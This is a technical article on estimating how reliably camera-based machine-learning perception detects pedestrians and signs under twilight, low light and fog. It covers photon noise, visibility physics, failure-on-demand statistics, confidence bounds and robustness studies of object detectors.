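# Estimating the reliability of machine-learning perception from light, twilight and visibility

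## What light, twilight and visibility do to a camera, and what reliability means

A perception component is the part of a system that turns sensor data, here mostly camera images, into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian ahead". Most such components use machine learning, and they make more errors in some lighting and weather than in others. To estimate a component's reliability is to estimate how often it will fail in actual use. This depends on how badly each environmental condition, such as twilight or 100 m visibility, affects the component, and on how often the system meets that condition.

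Suppose a car drives around a town on a December day from three in the afternoon until seven in the evening, and a camera behind its windscreen has to detect pedestrians throughout. The streets and the software stay the same, but daylight fades to almost nothing, street lamps and headlamps replace it, and fog may form.

### Light and twilight

Illuminance is the light falling on a surface, measured in lux. *Variation of outdoor illumination as a function of solar elevation* (Spitschan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2016) gives values of up to 100,000 lux for sunlight, about 0.2 for moonlight and about 0.001 for starlight. Astronomers divide the time between day and night into three twilights, defined by how far the sun's centre is below the horizon.

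| Period | Sun's centre below the horizon | Illuminance under a clear sky, from start to end in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Civil twilight | 0° to 6° | about 585–410 lux to 3.5–2 lux |
| Nautical twilight | 6° to 12° | about 3.5–2 lux to 0.008 lux |
| Astronomical twilight | 12° to 18° | about 0.008 lux to 0.0006 lux |

The angles come from the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Rise, Set, and Twilight Definitions*, and the lux values from the American Meteorological Society's glossary entries *Civil twilight*, *Nautical twilight* and *Astronomical twilight*. Illuminance falls by a factor of roughly 100 to 300 during civil twilight. According to the American Meteorological Society, the light at its end was historically considered just enough for outdoor work without lamps, but it is too little for driving.

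The light also changes fast. In *Mesopic Illumination in Natural Environments*, Pereyra, Lanca and colleagues (2026) took lux meter readings every ten minutes through sunset at a roof terrace, a forest pier and a shady park in and around Buenos Aires. At each place, the light fell from 40 lux to 0.1 lux in about 25 to 30 minutes, or roughly a halving every three minutes. A test log that records only "dusk" can therefore group images whose light differs 400-fold. Clock time is no better as a label, since the park reached 40 lux 15 to 20 minutes before the other two sites. These readings come from a few cloudless evenings at one latitude. Twilight lasts longer nearer the poles, and the U.S. Naval Observatory warns that cloud and local conditions change the light considerably.

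In a town, artificial light makes the table a poor guide to the street well before full night. Spitschan and colleagues measured the light from the sky in Philadelphia and at a remote state park. Artificial light dominated in the city once the sun was about 8° below the horizon, and the darkest readings at the park were about 100 times dimmer than the darkest in the city. The light also turned bluer through twilight, and in the city it then took on the spectrum of the sodium lamps. The measurements date from July 2014, and a town that has since changed its lamps will have a different night spectrum, so neither "night" nor a lux value fully specifies the light a camera receives.

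### Noise, exposure and gain

Light reaches a pixel as separate photons that arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average during an exposure, the count scatters from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N, because photon counts follow a Poisson distribution. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

N / √N = √N.

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. At the same exposure, with 100 times less light, it collects 100 photons and the ratio drops to 10. Over civil twilight, the ratio falls by a factor of about 10 to 17.

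The sensor's electronics also add noise when they read out the pixel. With a read noise of r, in the same units, the ratio becomes N / √(N + r²). For an illustrative r of 5, read noise lowers the ratio only from 10 to 9 for a pixel with 100 photons, but from 3.2 to 1.7 for a pixel with 10. In the darkest parts of an image, the ratio falls almost in proportion to the light, faster than under the square-root rule. Those parts often include the pedestrian. A dark coat that reflects 5% of the light returns a tenth as many photons as a pale one that reflects 50%, a loss equal to about ten minutes of dusk at the Buenos Aires rate.

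A camera can collect more light by keeping the shutter open longer, but this increases motion blur. Suppose that one metre at a distance of 20 m covers 100 pixels. A person crossing the road at that distance at 1.5 m/s moves 150 pixels a second across the image, which is 0.15 pixels during a 1-millisecond exposure and 4.5 pixels during a 30-millisecond one. If the car is turning at 10 degrees a second, the longer exposure blurs the entire scene by about ten pixels. A camera that takes 30 images a second cannot expose each one for more than 33 milliseconds, so lengthening the exposure from 1 millisecond can increase the light collected by a factor of at most 33, whereas the available light falls by a factor of 100 to 300 during civil twilight.

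Raising the gain brightens the picture by multiplying the signal after the sensor has collected it. This also multiplies the photon noise by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to photon noise doesn't change. Each camera model has its own rules for combining longer exposure with higher gain, and two cameras in the same 5 lux can therefore deliver quite different images to the same software.

### Fog and meteorological visibility

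Fog takes away contrast rather than light. Droplets scatter part of the light from a pedestrian out of the path to the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Meteorologists call this added light airlight. Let β be the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which the air removes light from a beam. An object of brightness L₀, at distance d, then appears with brightness

L(d) = L₀ exp(−βd) + L_h (1 − exp(−βd)),

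where L_h is the brightness of the sky at the horizon. Contrast is the difference between object and horizon, divided by the brightness of the horizon. Inserting L(d) gives

C(d) = C₀ exp(−βd),

a relation that Koschmieder established in 1924. Meteorological visibility is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the distance V satisfies exp(−βV) = 0.05, so V = ln 20 / β, or about 3/β. At 100 m visibility β is about 0.03 per metre, and an object 25 m away keeps 47% of its contrast, one at 50 m 22%, and one at 75 m 11%.

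The 5% threshold is a convention set out in *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the guide to instruments from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate. Koschmieder had proposed 2%, and others have proposed values from 0.77% to 20%. With 2%, the fog just described would have a visibility of 130 m. The advantage of a fixed threshold, as the American Meteorological Society's *Meteorological range* explains, is that the result depends only on the air and not on the observer's eyesight. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, automatic weather stations instead use sensors to measure the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength, which is close to the contrast-based distance in most cases but not identical.

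None of these thresholds describes what a camera can detect. Whether a perception component can pick out a pedestrian at 22% contrast depends on how noisy the image is. Fog lowers contrast and darkness raises relative noise, so their effects multiply. If a background pixel collects N photons, a black object at this contrast differs from the background by 0.22N photons, against a scatter of √N, which gives a ratio of 0.22√N. The pedestrian therefore stands 22 standard deviations from the background at 10,000 photons per pixel, but only 2.2 at 100. Software can still pool evidence from the many pixels a pedestrian covers, but testing fog at noon and darkness in clear air doesn't test their combined effect.

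The formula is also unreliable at night. WMO states that Koschmieder's relation holds only under uniform illumination along the whole path, but headlamps light up the fog directly in front of the car and leave the far end dark. The light that a lamp throws on a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance and also by a factor of exp(−βd). At 100 m visibility, a pedestrian 50 m away receives about 12% of the light they would receive at 25 m, and the reflected part must still get back through the fog to the camera. Reported visibility does not account for these effects, because WMO defines visibility at night as the distance at which the object could be seen if the general light were raised to daylight level, so the same fog has the same visibility at noon and at midnight. For rain and snow, WMO advises more care even with the basic relation between visibility and extinction, and no such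 formula covers drops on the windscreen.

### From accuracy to reliability

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the component gives the correct output. The cases are usually single images, and whoever assembled the test set decided how many show noon and how many show dusk.

Reliability figures are based on demands, which are occasions when the component must give a correct output, such as an encounter with a pedestrian. A five-second encounter spans 150 frames at 30 images a second. Missing the person in ten scattered frames may be harmless, but missing them until it is too late to brake is a failure, however many later frames are correct. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from its actual use. Multiplying this probability by the number of demands per hour gives the failure rate. A car that meets 20 pedestrians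 an hour, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per encounter, averages 0.002 failures per hour, or one every 500 hours.

Two terms describe "actual use". The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is specified to operate. A manufacturer may, for instance, exclude visibility below 100 m. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the conditions and inputs that the system meets in use, so it also covers how often each occurs. Suppose a component fails on 1 in 10,000 demands by day and 1 in 100 after dark. If a tenth of its demands come after dark, it fails about once in 920 demands. If half of them do, as may happen on our December drive, it fails about once in 200. The software, the operational design domain and the benchmark accuracy are the same in both cases.

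Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average benchmark accuracy measures what a system is capable of and does not amount to a reliability claim. A reliability claim, in their view, needs a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence. For the car, failure might be defined as "no detection by the last moment at which braking would avoid a collision". The envelope would specify the roads, light levels, visibility and expected mix of inputs. The evidence would come from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while the software and the conditions stay materially the same. The article is a perspective paper about AI systems of every kind, and its requirements are those of ordinary reliability engineering applied to AI.

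A count of failures is of little use without the exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Companies that tested automated cars in California had to report disengagements, the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. For December 2017 to November 2019, Pan and colleagues count 224 for Waymo and 58 for Zoox, but Waymo had fewer per 1,000 miles, 0.083 against Zoox's 0.593. Similarly, a count of pedestrians missed at dusk is of little use without the number of pedestrians who were there. The disengagement records are old and cover whole vehicles rather than perception alone. The count also depends heavily on how failure is defined, because a car that behaves dangerously while nobody intervenes produces no disengagement.

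Evidence from a limited number of tests leaves a margin. Engineers express it as an upper confidence bound, a value that, by a procedure with a stated success rate such as 95%, lies above the true failure probability. The simplest case is a test without any failure. If the true probability is p, the chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

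p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

(The 3 is the same ln 20 as in the visibility formula, since both calculations solve for the point where an exponential decay reaches 5%.) With 300 pedestrians and no miss, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The 95% means that, in the long run, at most one in twenty bounds computed this way falls below the true value. All of this requires that the trials are independent, that nobody changes the component in the meantime, and that testers draw the trials from the operational profile. Because of this last condition, even 30,000 pedestrians at noon give no bound for dusk.

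### Failures with nothing broken

Classical safety engineering for cars deals with faults, such as a dead sensor chip or a corrupted memory cell, but a camera can perform poorly at dusk without any fault. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, in 2022 to address such cases. The standard distinguishes functional insufficiencies from triggering conditions. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's specification or performance that is always present, such as a component that detects people in dark clothing poorly when the image is noisy. A triggering condition is a specific feature of the driving situation that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour, such as a person in a dark coat stepping off the kerb twenty minutes after sunset. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and neither the driver nor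 another part of the system prevents the collision.

Restarting the system or replacing the camera with an identical one does not prevent the failure from returning with the condition. Developers can instead improve the component, add another sensor or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. ISO 21448 also distinguishes hazardous situations that developers know about from those they don't, and its aim is to reduce both. Testing can confirm a suspected problem at dusk fairly directly, but it is much harder to find a hazardous combination that nobody thought of, such as wet asphalt, low sun and a reflective jacket.

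A trained network given the same image will normally produce the same output. When nothing is broken, the probability in "probability of failure on demand" therefore comes mostly from which situations the car happens to meet, not from parts wearing out at random. An estimate is only as good as its account of those situations, and researchers and engineers hold four views on how environmental conditions should enter that account. The most direct method is to weight by condition. Engineers measure the failure probability in each named condition, multiply it by that condition's share of all demands and add up the products, as in the example of the component that fails more often after dark. Critics of this method say that "dusk" or "fog" covers scenes too different from one another, and that the estimate must come from the images themselves. Others want the system to estimate its reliability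 in each situation as it runs. A fourth group would count only the errors that matter to the whole system, since a pedestrian missed for half a second at 80 m may never affect the braking.

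## How far recognition accuracy falls in poor light and poor visibility

Engineers need a failure probability for each condition before they can weight these probabilities by the operational profile. Researchers measure how recognition depends on light and weather by sorting real images by condition, altering clear images in graded steps, varying the weather in a simulator, or measuring the light or contrast at the scene while the camera records. The methods differ in what the tester holds constant. Most of them do not give a failure probability per demand, so their results must be converted before they can be used in a reliability estimate.

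### Sorting real images by condition

The easiest method is to compute accuracy for each label, such as "night" or "foggy", in a large collection of road images. The images contain real noise, glare and wet asphalt, but the tester controls only which label to select. Night images may come from different streets than day images and show fewer people, so lower accuracy at night can reflect different scenes as well as less light. The camera's effect on the images is also unknown. Many studies use Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a collection of dashcam images. According to *High-Dynamic-Range Tone Mapping in Intelligent Automotive Systems*, the BDD cameras set their exposure automatically, so they had already compensated for part of the change in light.

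The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A detector outputs boxes, each with an object class and a confidence, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled object of that class by enough, often half. Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. mAP combines misses and false alarms over many classes and confidence levels, so a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 doesn't show how many pedestrians the detector missed.

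The gap between day and night also depends on the detector's training images. In *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions*, Lin, Parsi and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of YOLOv5, a fast detector that finds and classifies objects in a single pass, on five different sets of 32,000 BDD images. One set was all day, one was all night, and three were mixtures. They kept the mix of object classes as similar as possible across the sets, and tested each trained version on 5,000 images each from day, night, a mixture of the two, and dusk or dawn.

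The version trained only on day images scored highest by day, and the version trained only on night images scored highest at night. Replacing 10,000 of the night-only version's training images with day images raised its daytime score by 16%, and the opposite exchange raised the day-only version's night score by 10%. A larger share of day images did not always improve daytime results, since the version trained on equal shares of day and night images scored higher by day than the one trained on 70% day images. Three detectors of other designs showed the same overall trend.

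How far accuracy falls after dark depends on both the detector and its training data, so a team that retrains its detector has to measure the fall again. Developers train many public detectors on COCO, a collection of more than 330,000 images, but Lin and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 2% of the images show low light. Some of the weakness of off-the-shelf detectors at night may come from this shortage rather than from the darkness itself.

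### Altering images in graded steps

Testers can isolate the effect of fog, rain or darkness by using software to add it to a clear image at increasing strengths, while the street and the pedestrian stay the same. However, the strength is only a software setting, and the altered image may not resemble a photograph taken in real conditions.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026) used this method in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* to find the strength at which detection becomes unreliable. They took 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, and applied seven effects in steps of 2.5% of full strength. For each image they recorded the lowest strength at which the detector's output differed from its output on the clear original. Outputs count as the same if they name the same class and their boxes overlap sufficiently. The mean of these strengths over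 all images is the average first failure coefficient, where 1 is full strength.

| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Rain | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Snow | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Shadow | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sun flare | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Brightening | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Darkening | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
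| Mean | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Faster R-CNN, a slower design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, kept its accuracy longest as each effect grew stronger. YOLOv11s is several versions newer than YOLOv5s but only about as robust, so progress on ordinary benchmarks did not add much robustness here.

Pettersen and Zhu treat these averages as operating limits, and expect Faster R-CNN to fail above 70% fog. An average is too high a limit, because if the first failures are spread symmetrically around it, half of the images have already failed at that strength. The standard deviation for Faster R-CNN in fog is 0.18, so if the failures are normally distributed, 5% of the images would already have failed at a strength of about 0.40. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that a safe threshold may have to take the standard deviation into account.

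Pettersen and Zhu also define failure unusually, by comparing the detector's output with its own output on the clear image rather than with the truth. A detector that misses a pedestrian in both the clear image and the foggy one therefore counts as stable. They also kept only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector can lose a pedestrian without affecting its score as long as it still finds the car next to them.

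The results for darkness and snow depend heavily on the software used to simulate them. Darkening had little effect on any detector's confidence up to a strength of 90–95%. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the models can work at night, although dimming a finished picture doesn't add the photon noise of a real dusk image. In snow, all four detectors lost confidence sharply between 0 and 2.5% strength, then gradually regained it as the snow thickened. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drop to the software because it affected every detector at once. A search that stops at the first failure may miss a later recovery like this one. Pettersen and Zhu also say the strengths still need calibrating against real measurements, such as visibility in metres for fog. Until then, "70% fog" can't serve as a boundary of an operational design domain.

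A second experiment tested whether training on altered images helps. It used four successive versions of the Oxford Brookes autonomous racing team's detector for racetrack cones, all based on YOLOv5s. On 100 real track images with the same seven effects applied, the first version, which had no weather training, averaged 83.9%. The second, trained on altered images, averaged 89.6%. After two further rounds of training, one with more altered images and one with natural images of bad weather, the averages were slightly lower but still above the first version's. Scores improved most for sun flare, from 65% to 92.5%. In snow, all three retrained versions did worse than the first, which scored 72.4%; the best of them scored 69.7%.

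Pettersen and Zhu interpret this as diminishing returns and possibly "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The team also changed the kind of images between rounds, for instance by adding orange cones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training. With one model per stage and 100 test images, the small declines after the second version may be chance. The result in snow is still a good reason to retest every condition after retraining, including those the new images should have improved.

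### Varying the conditions in a simulator

A simulator lets the tester set the weather, the height of the sun and the position of every object, and repeat a drive with one setting changed. The tester also knows exactly where each object is, so nobody has to label images. It is less certain how closely rendered rain resembles real rain, and how often each combination of settings occurs on real roads.

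In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They varied cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height in three steps each, giving 3⁵ = 243 weather conditions. Four degrees of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to a heavily obscured one, brought the total to 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and further obstacles, such as trees, graffiti and altered signs. The number of combinations limits this approach, because eight steps per factor would give 32,768 weather conditions.

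Five detectors processed every scenario, and each gave a confidence between 0 and 1 that it saw a stop sign. Values below 0.20 counted as 0. Vassilev and colleagues called a scenario safe if the average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and stayed above that level afterwards. The stopping distance in metres is

s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f),

for a speed s in km/h, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f. At 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and a dry road (f = 0.75), it comes to about 26 m, and the study used 25.55 m.

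Fog and the height of the sun affected the detectors more than the other weather settings did. The individual cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe show the effect of occlusion most clearly.

| Scenario | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|
| Clear day, sign fully visible | well before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | 13.55 m |
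| Sun 10° below the horizon, heavy rain, same ambulance | about 12.55 m |
| Day, heavy rain and some cloud, same ambulance | 11–12 m |
| Sun 10° below the horizon, cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | 11–12 m |

The ambulance in front of the sign delayed detection by more than 12 m on its own. Bad weather added only another 1 to 2.5 m, which a car at this speed covers in under 0.2 seconds. Testing the weather with nothing in front of the sign would therefore have missed most of the delay. These are selected cases, however, and Vassilev and colleagues report trends and examples rather than a failure rate for each condition.

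The criterion is too lenient for the rainy scenarios. Vassilev and colleagues use the formula to calculate a stopping distance of 50.7 m on a wet road (f = 0.25), but they kept 25.55 m throughout. Rain makes the sign harder to recognise and doubles the distance at which the car needs to recognise it, but the test covers only the first effect. The criterion is strict in another respect, because it averages the confidence of five detectors. If four are 93% confident and the fifth detects nothing, the average is 0.74 and the scenario fails, although a car that used any of the first four would have stopped.

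Vassilev and colleagues also use the spread of the five confidences to measure how sensitive perception is to the conditions. But this spread measures disagreement, which can be low even when every detector is wrong. Suppose a share q of the detectors give the sign a confidence of 1 and the rest give 0. The standard deviation is then √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.49 if three of the five find the sign and zero if all find it or all miss it. As fog thickens from nothing to opaque, disagreement therefore rises and then falls, while the number of misses keeps growing.

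In one of two test drives on a real road, at 25 mph (40 km/h), a person stood partly in front of the stop sign. All five detectors missed the sign from 39 m down to the stopping distance of 19 m, and their average confidence did not reach 0.75 until about 13 m. Vassilev and colleagues call this a systemic failure and warn that low disagreement combined with low confidence signals danger. Without a label showing whether a sign is present, though, five detectors that all miss a sign look the same as five that correctly detect none. All five were also trained on COCO, which has few low-light images, so they may share weaknesses after dark.

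### Measuring at the scene and fitting a curve

To set a limit in lux or in metres of visibility, someone has to take readings on site. In this fourth design, testers stage encounters on a closed road and record the illuminance or visibility for each one. They control the target, its clothing and its distance, but they have to wait for the right weather. Other factors, such as the light's colour and the camera's exposure, change along with the light level. The method is slow, but public datasets can't replace it. Lin and colleagues say the field still needs a large dataset with a lux value for every image.

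It matters where the meter stands. A reading on a roof describes the sky, whereas the camera depends on the light that reaches the pedestrian. Lin and colleagues cite an effective range of about 50 m for low-beam headlamps, and of only about 10 m for a pedestrian dressed in black. For road markings, even the illuminance at the right spot isn't enough, because detection depends on the contrast between line and asphalt,

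C = (L_line − L_road) / L_road,

where L is the luminance, the light that a surface sends towards the camera. A line three times as bright as the road has a contrast of 2. After rain, a film of water can reflect the headlamp beam forwards, away from the car, and the contrast may almost vanish although the lux meter shows the same value as before.

Suppose a team stages 100 encounters with a pedestrian dummy at each of five light levels, and the component detects the dummy in time as follows.

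| Illuminance at the dummy | 0.3 lux | 1 lux | 3 lux | 10 lux | 30 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections in 100 encounters | 17 | 50 | 81 | 95 | 99 |

A common choice for such data is the logistic curve,

p(E) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log₁₀E − m))),

in which p is the probability of detection at illuminance E. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(log₁₀E − m), so the logarithm of the odds of detection rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the light. Here m marks the point where the component detects half of the dummies, and k is the steepness. Using the logarithm means that a fall from 10 to 5 lux counts as much as one from 2 to 1. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the k and m under which the observed hits and misses would have been most probable. For these counts the result is k ≈ 3 and m ≈ 0, or a 50% chance at 1 lux.

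To find a limit of acceptable use, the team chooses a required detection probability p* and solves for the light:

log₁₀E* = m + ln(p* / (1 − p*)) / k.

For 95% this gives 9.6 lux. Since 500 encounters leave some uncertainty in k and m, a careful team would instead use about 14 lux, where the lower confidence limit of the curve reaches 95%. Light at dusk in Buenos Aires was measured to halve every three minutes, and at that rate the higher threshold would end operation less than two minutes earlier.

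A limit for a much stricter requirement depends mostly on the choice of curve. For a detection probability of 99.99%, the logistic formula gives about 1,200 lux, which is brighter than the start of civil twilight under a clear sky. The cumulative normal curve is an equally common choice. If it agrees with the logistic curve at 50% and 95%, the two differ by at most about two percentage points at the five light levels, which is too little to detect with 100 encounters per level. Yet its limit for 99.99% is about 165 lux, well into civil twilight. With the same data, the car would have to stop before sunset or some time after it, depending on a formula that nobody can check at that probability. A fitted curve is useful for setting a limit near the probabilities that the team has observed, but a claim of one failure in 10,000 needs far more encounters.

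Often, some misses have nothing to do with light, such as when a parked van half hides a dummy. If these misses occur in 2% of cases, the curve levels off at 98%, and a requirement of 99% can't be met however good the light is. The model then needs a third parameter for this ceiling, because without it the fitted curve is too shallow.

Curves for visibility use the logarithm of the visibility in place of log₁₀E, and they also depend on distance. A pedestrian 50 m away at 100 m visibility has the same contrast as one 100 m away at 200 m visibility, but is twice as tall in the image. The team therefore needs a separate curve for each distance or a model that includes distance. When fog and darkness occur together, the model must include light, visibility and a term for their interaction, and the limit becomes a line on a chart of light against visibility instead of a single number.

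### Human recognition as the limit

All of these methods require someone to decide how much loss is acceptable. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed basing that decision on human vision. If a change to an image does not impair people's recognition, it should not impair the component's either. They therefore require the component to be at least as accurate on images changed within the range that people tolerate as it is on the originals. They also require its answers to stay the same about as often as they do under minimal changes, which testers can check without knowing the correct answers.

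The same brightness setting may ruin one image and improve another, so finding the tolerated range requires a common scale. Hu and colleagues use visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains in the altered version. They define the visual change as 1 − VIF, and set it to 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the image.

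About 2,000 online participants then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The study used eight kinds of alteration, including brightness, contrast, blur, frost and noise. Each kind had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five participants judged each image. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results, and used a binomial test to find the amount of change at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. These accuracy limits were 0.98 for blur, 0.91 for noise, 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for contrast. For brightness, the results table gives 0.87, but the text gives 0.8.

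None of the 13 image classifiers tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. Many of the shortfalls look small when measured in accuracy. ResNet50, a standard classifier of the time, was right on 99.56% of the original images and 99.17% of those with altered brightness, but this means its error rate almost doubled, from 0.44% to 0.83%. On a collection of very small images, one model's error rate rose from 0.6% to 8.7% under changes of contrast. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method treats the model as a black box and also works for newer ones.

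The proposal avoids an arbitrary choice of fog or blur strength. Hu and colleagues found that a widely used set of altered test images covered less than the range humans tolerate for some effects and more for others. But the limit of that range is the point where a drop in human accuracy becomes statistically detectable, so an experiment with more participants would detect a smaller drop and give a narrower range. The range also applies only to similar images and the same task. For frost, it ended at 0.84 on the larger images and at 0.61 on the very small ones.

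Looking at a picture on a screen for a fifth of a second also differs from driving at dusk, when people look for longer, see movement and have eyes adapted to the dark. The component's accuracy is averaged over the whole tolerated range, so good results on slightly altered images can hide poor ones near the limit. For a car, the largest gap is that the rule sets no requirement for conditions where people see badly too. A pedestrian in a dark coat at 1 lux may lie outside the human range, but the car still has to avoid them.

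### Twilight on its own and merged with night

Lin and colleagues scored dusk and dawn separately from day and night. They also added about 3,500 twilight images to each training set, which improved results both by day and at night. The gain was largest, at 7.6%, for the detector otherwise trained only on night images, though part of it may come from having 11% more images. The twilight scores are also in doubt because some images may have been used for both training and testing. BDD has only about 6,000 dusk and dawn images, fewer than the 3,500 for training and 5,000 for testing combined.

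BDD uses one label for dusk and dawn, and Lin and colleagues call the boundaries between such labels subjective. The definition they cite covers civil, nautical and astronomical twilight, so a single "dusk/dawn" score can average over conditions ranging from almost day to fully night.

Vassilev and colleagues merge the categories differently in their simulator study. They treat a sun 10° below the horizon as night, although this is nautical twilight. The next sun position in their first set of scenarios is 23° above the horizon, so none of the 972 scenarios falls in civil twilight. In the second set, they describe a sun 10° above the horizon as dusk-like, although this is day by the astronomical definition. In one scenario, they attribute glare to a sun 10° below the horizon, which could not shine into a real camera.

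Twilight needs separate tests even with better cameras. *High-Dynamic-Range Tone Mapping in Intelligent Automotive Systems* uses test images from a camera with a dynamic range of 120 decibels, which means the brightest light it can record is a million times as intense as the faintest. The images cover daylight, twilight and night, but there are only about 370 of them. An equal split would leave about 120 for twilight, and even 120 independent trials without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 2.5%.

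Merging twilight with night can make an estimated failure probability too high or too low. Suppose a component fails on 1 in 1,000 demands in twilight and on 1 in 100 at night. A test set labelled "dark" that contains equal numbers of both would give a failure probability of 0.55%. For a commuter's car that meets 80% of its after-sunset demands in twilight, the true probability is 0.28%, about half the estimate. For a taxi that works through the night and meets only 5% of its after-sunset demands in twilight, the true probability is 0.96%, so the test understates the risk by more than 40%.

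## The view that reliability must be estimated from the images, not from named conditions

Weighting each condition's failure probability by how often the condition occurs works only if the tests within a condition contain the same mix of scenes as actual use. Suppose that at 5 lux and 200 m visibility a component misses 1 in 20 pedestrians in dark clothing and 1 in 1,000 in pale clothing. If a quarter of the pedestrians in the tests wear dark clothing, the measured failure probability is 1.3%. If three quarters of pedestrians wear dark clothing on a January evening, the true probability is 3.8%, even though the light and visibility readings are the same.

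The tester could add clothing to the list of conditions, but wet asphalt, oncoming headlamps and the camera's exposure also matter. Ten such features with three levels each give 59,049 combinations. Some researchers therefore define the operational profile over the images that the component receives. Anything that changes a camera-only component's output must first change the image, so a profile over images also covers features that nobody has named.

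Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, weight a network's error on each input by the probability of that input in use. They treat the result as the probability of failure on demand, with each camera image as one demand. Later papers from the same group call it the probability of misclassification per input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

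where I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies the image x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. The weighted sum over conditions is the same integral cut into a few large pieces. It is exact for pieces of any size if the tests within each piece follow the distribution of actual use. In small pieces this matters less, because the inputs in a piece are nearly alike.

### From cells to a failure probability

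*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turned this definition into a procedure, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) developed it further. Both papers explain the procedure with a challenge from the rail technology company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a unit square and belongs to a class, such as a red or a green traffic light.

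The tester begins by dividing the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell share one true label. This relies on the observation that, in real image collections, images with different labels are at least a distance 2r apart. Distance means the largest difference in any single coordinate or pixel value, and testers have to estimate r from their data. In the example, the two closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart. Square cells with a side of 0.004 therefore put points with different labels in different cells, and 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them fill the square.

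Each cell then needs a probability of occurring in use. Kernel density estimation places a smooth hump over every observed point and averages the humps, so regions with many points get a high density. In one dimension the formula is

Op(x) ≈ (1 / nh) Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h),

where X₁ to Xₙ are the observed points, K is the shape of the hump and h is its width. Multiplying the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area gives its probability, Opᵢ. The points need no labels for this, which makes it cheaper to collect many of them.

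To find λᵢ, the share of a cell's inputs that the network misclassifies, the tester draws random inputs from the cell and counts the wrong answers. If the cell contains labelled points, their label decides what counts as wrong. If it contains points with different labels, the tester sets λᵢ to 1 as a precaution. If it contains no points at all, the network's own majority answer counts as the truth. The estimate for the whole input space is the sum

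λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Both factors are themselves estimates with a variance. For Opᵢ, it comes from repeating the density estimate on resampled data, and for λᵢ from the spread of the test results. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the sum is

V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ]),

and the upper confidence bound at 97.5% is E[λ] + 1.96 √V[λ].

The density estimates are not independent. The humps in the example have a width of 0.2, or fifty cells, so a single data point raises the estimated probability of thousands of cells. Misclassified cells tend to lie side by side along the boundary between two classes. Errors in the density estimate add up there, so the formula underestimates the variance. Dong and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is hard to justify and say that it mainly keeps the mathematics tractable.

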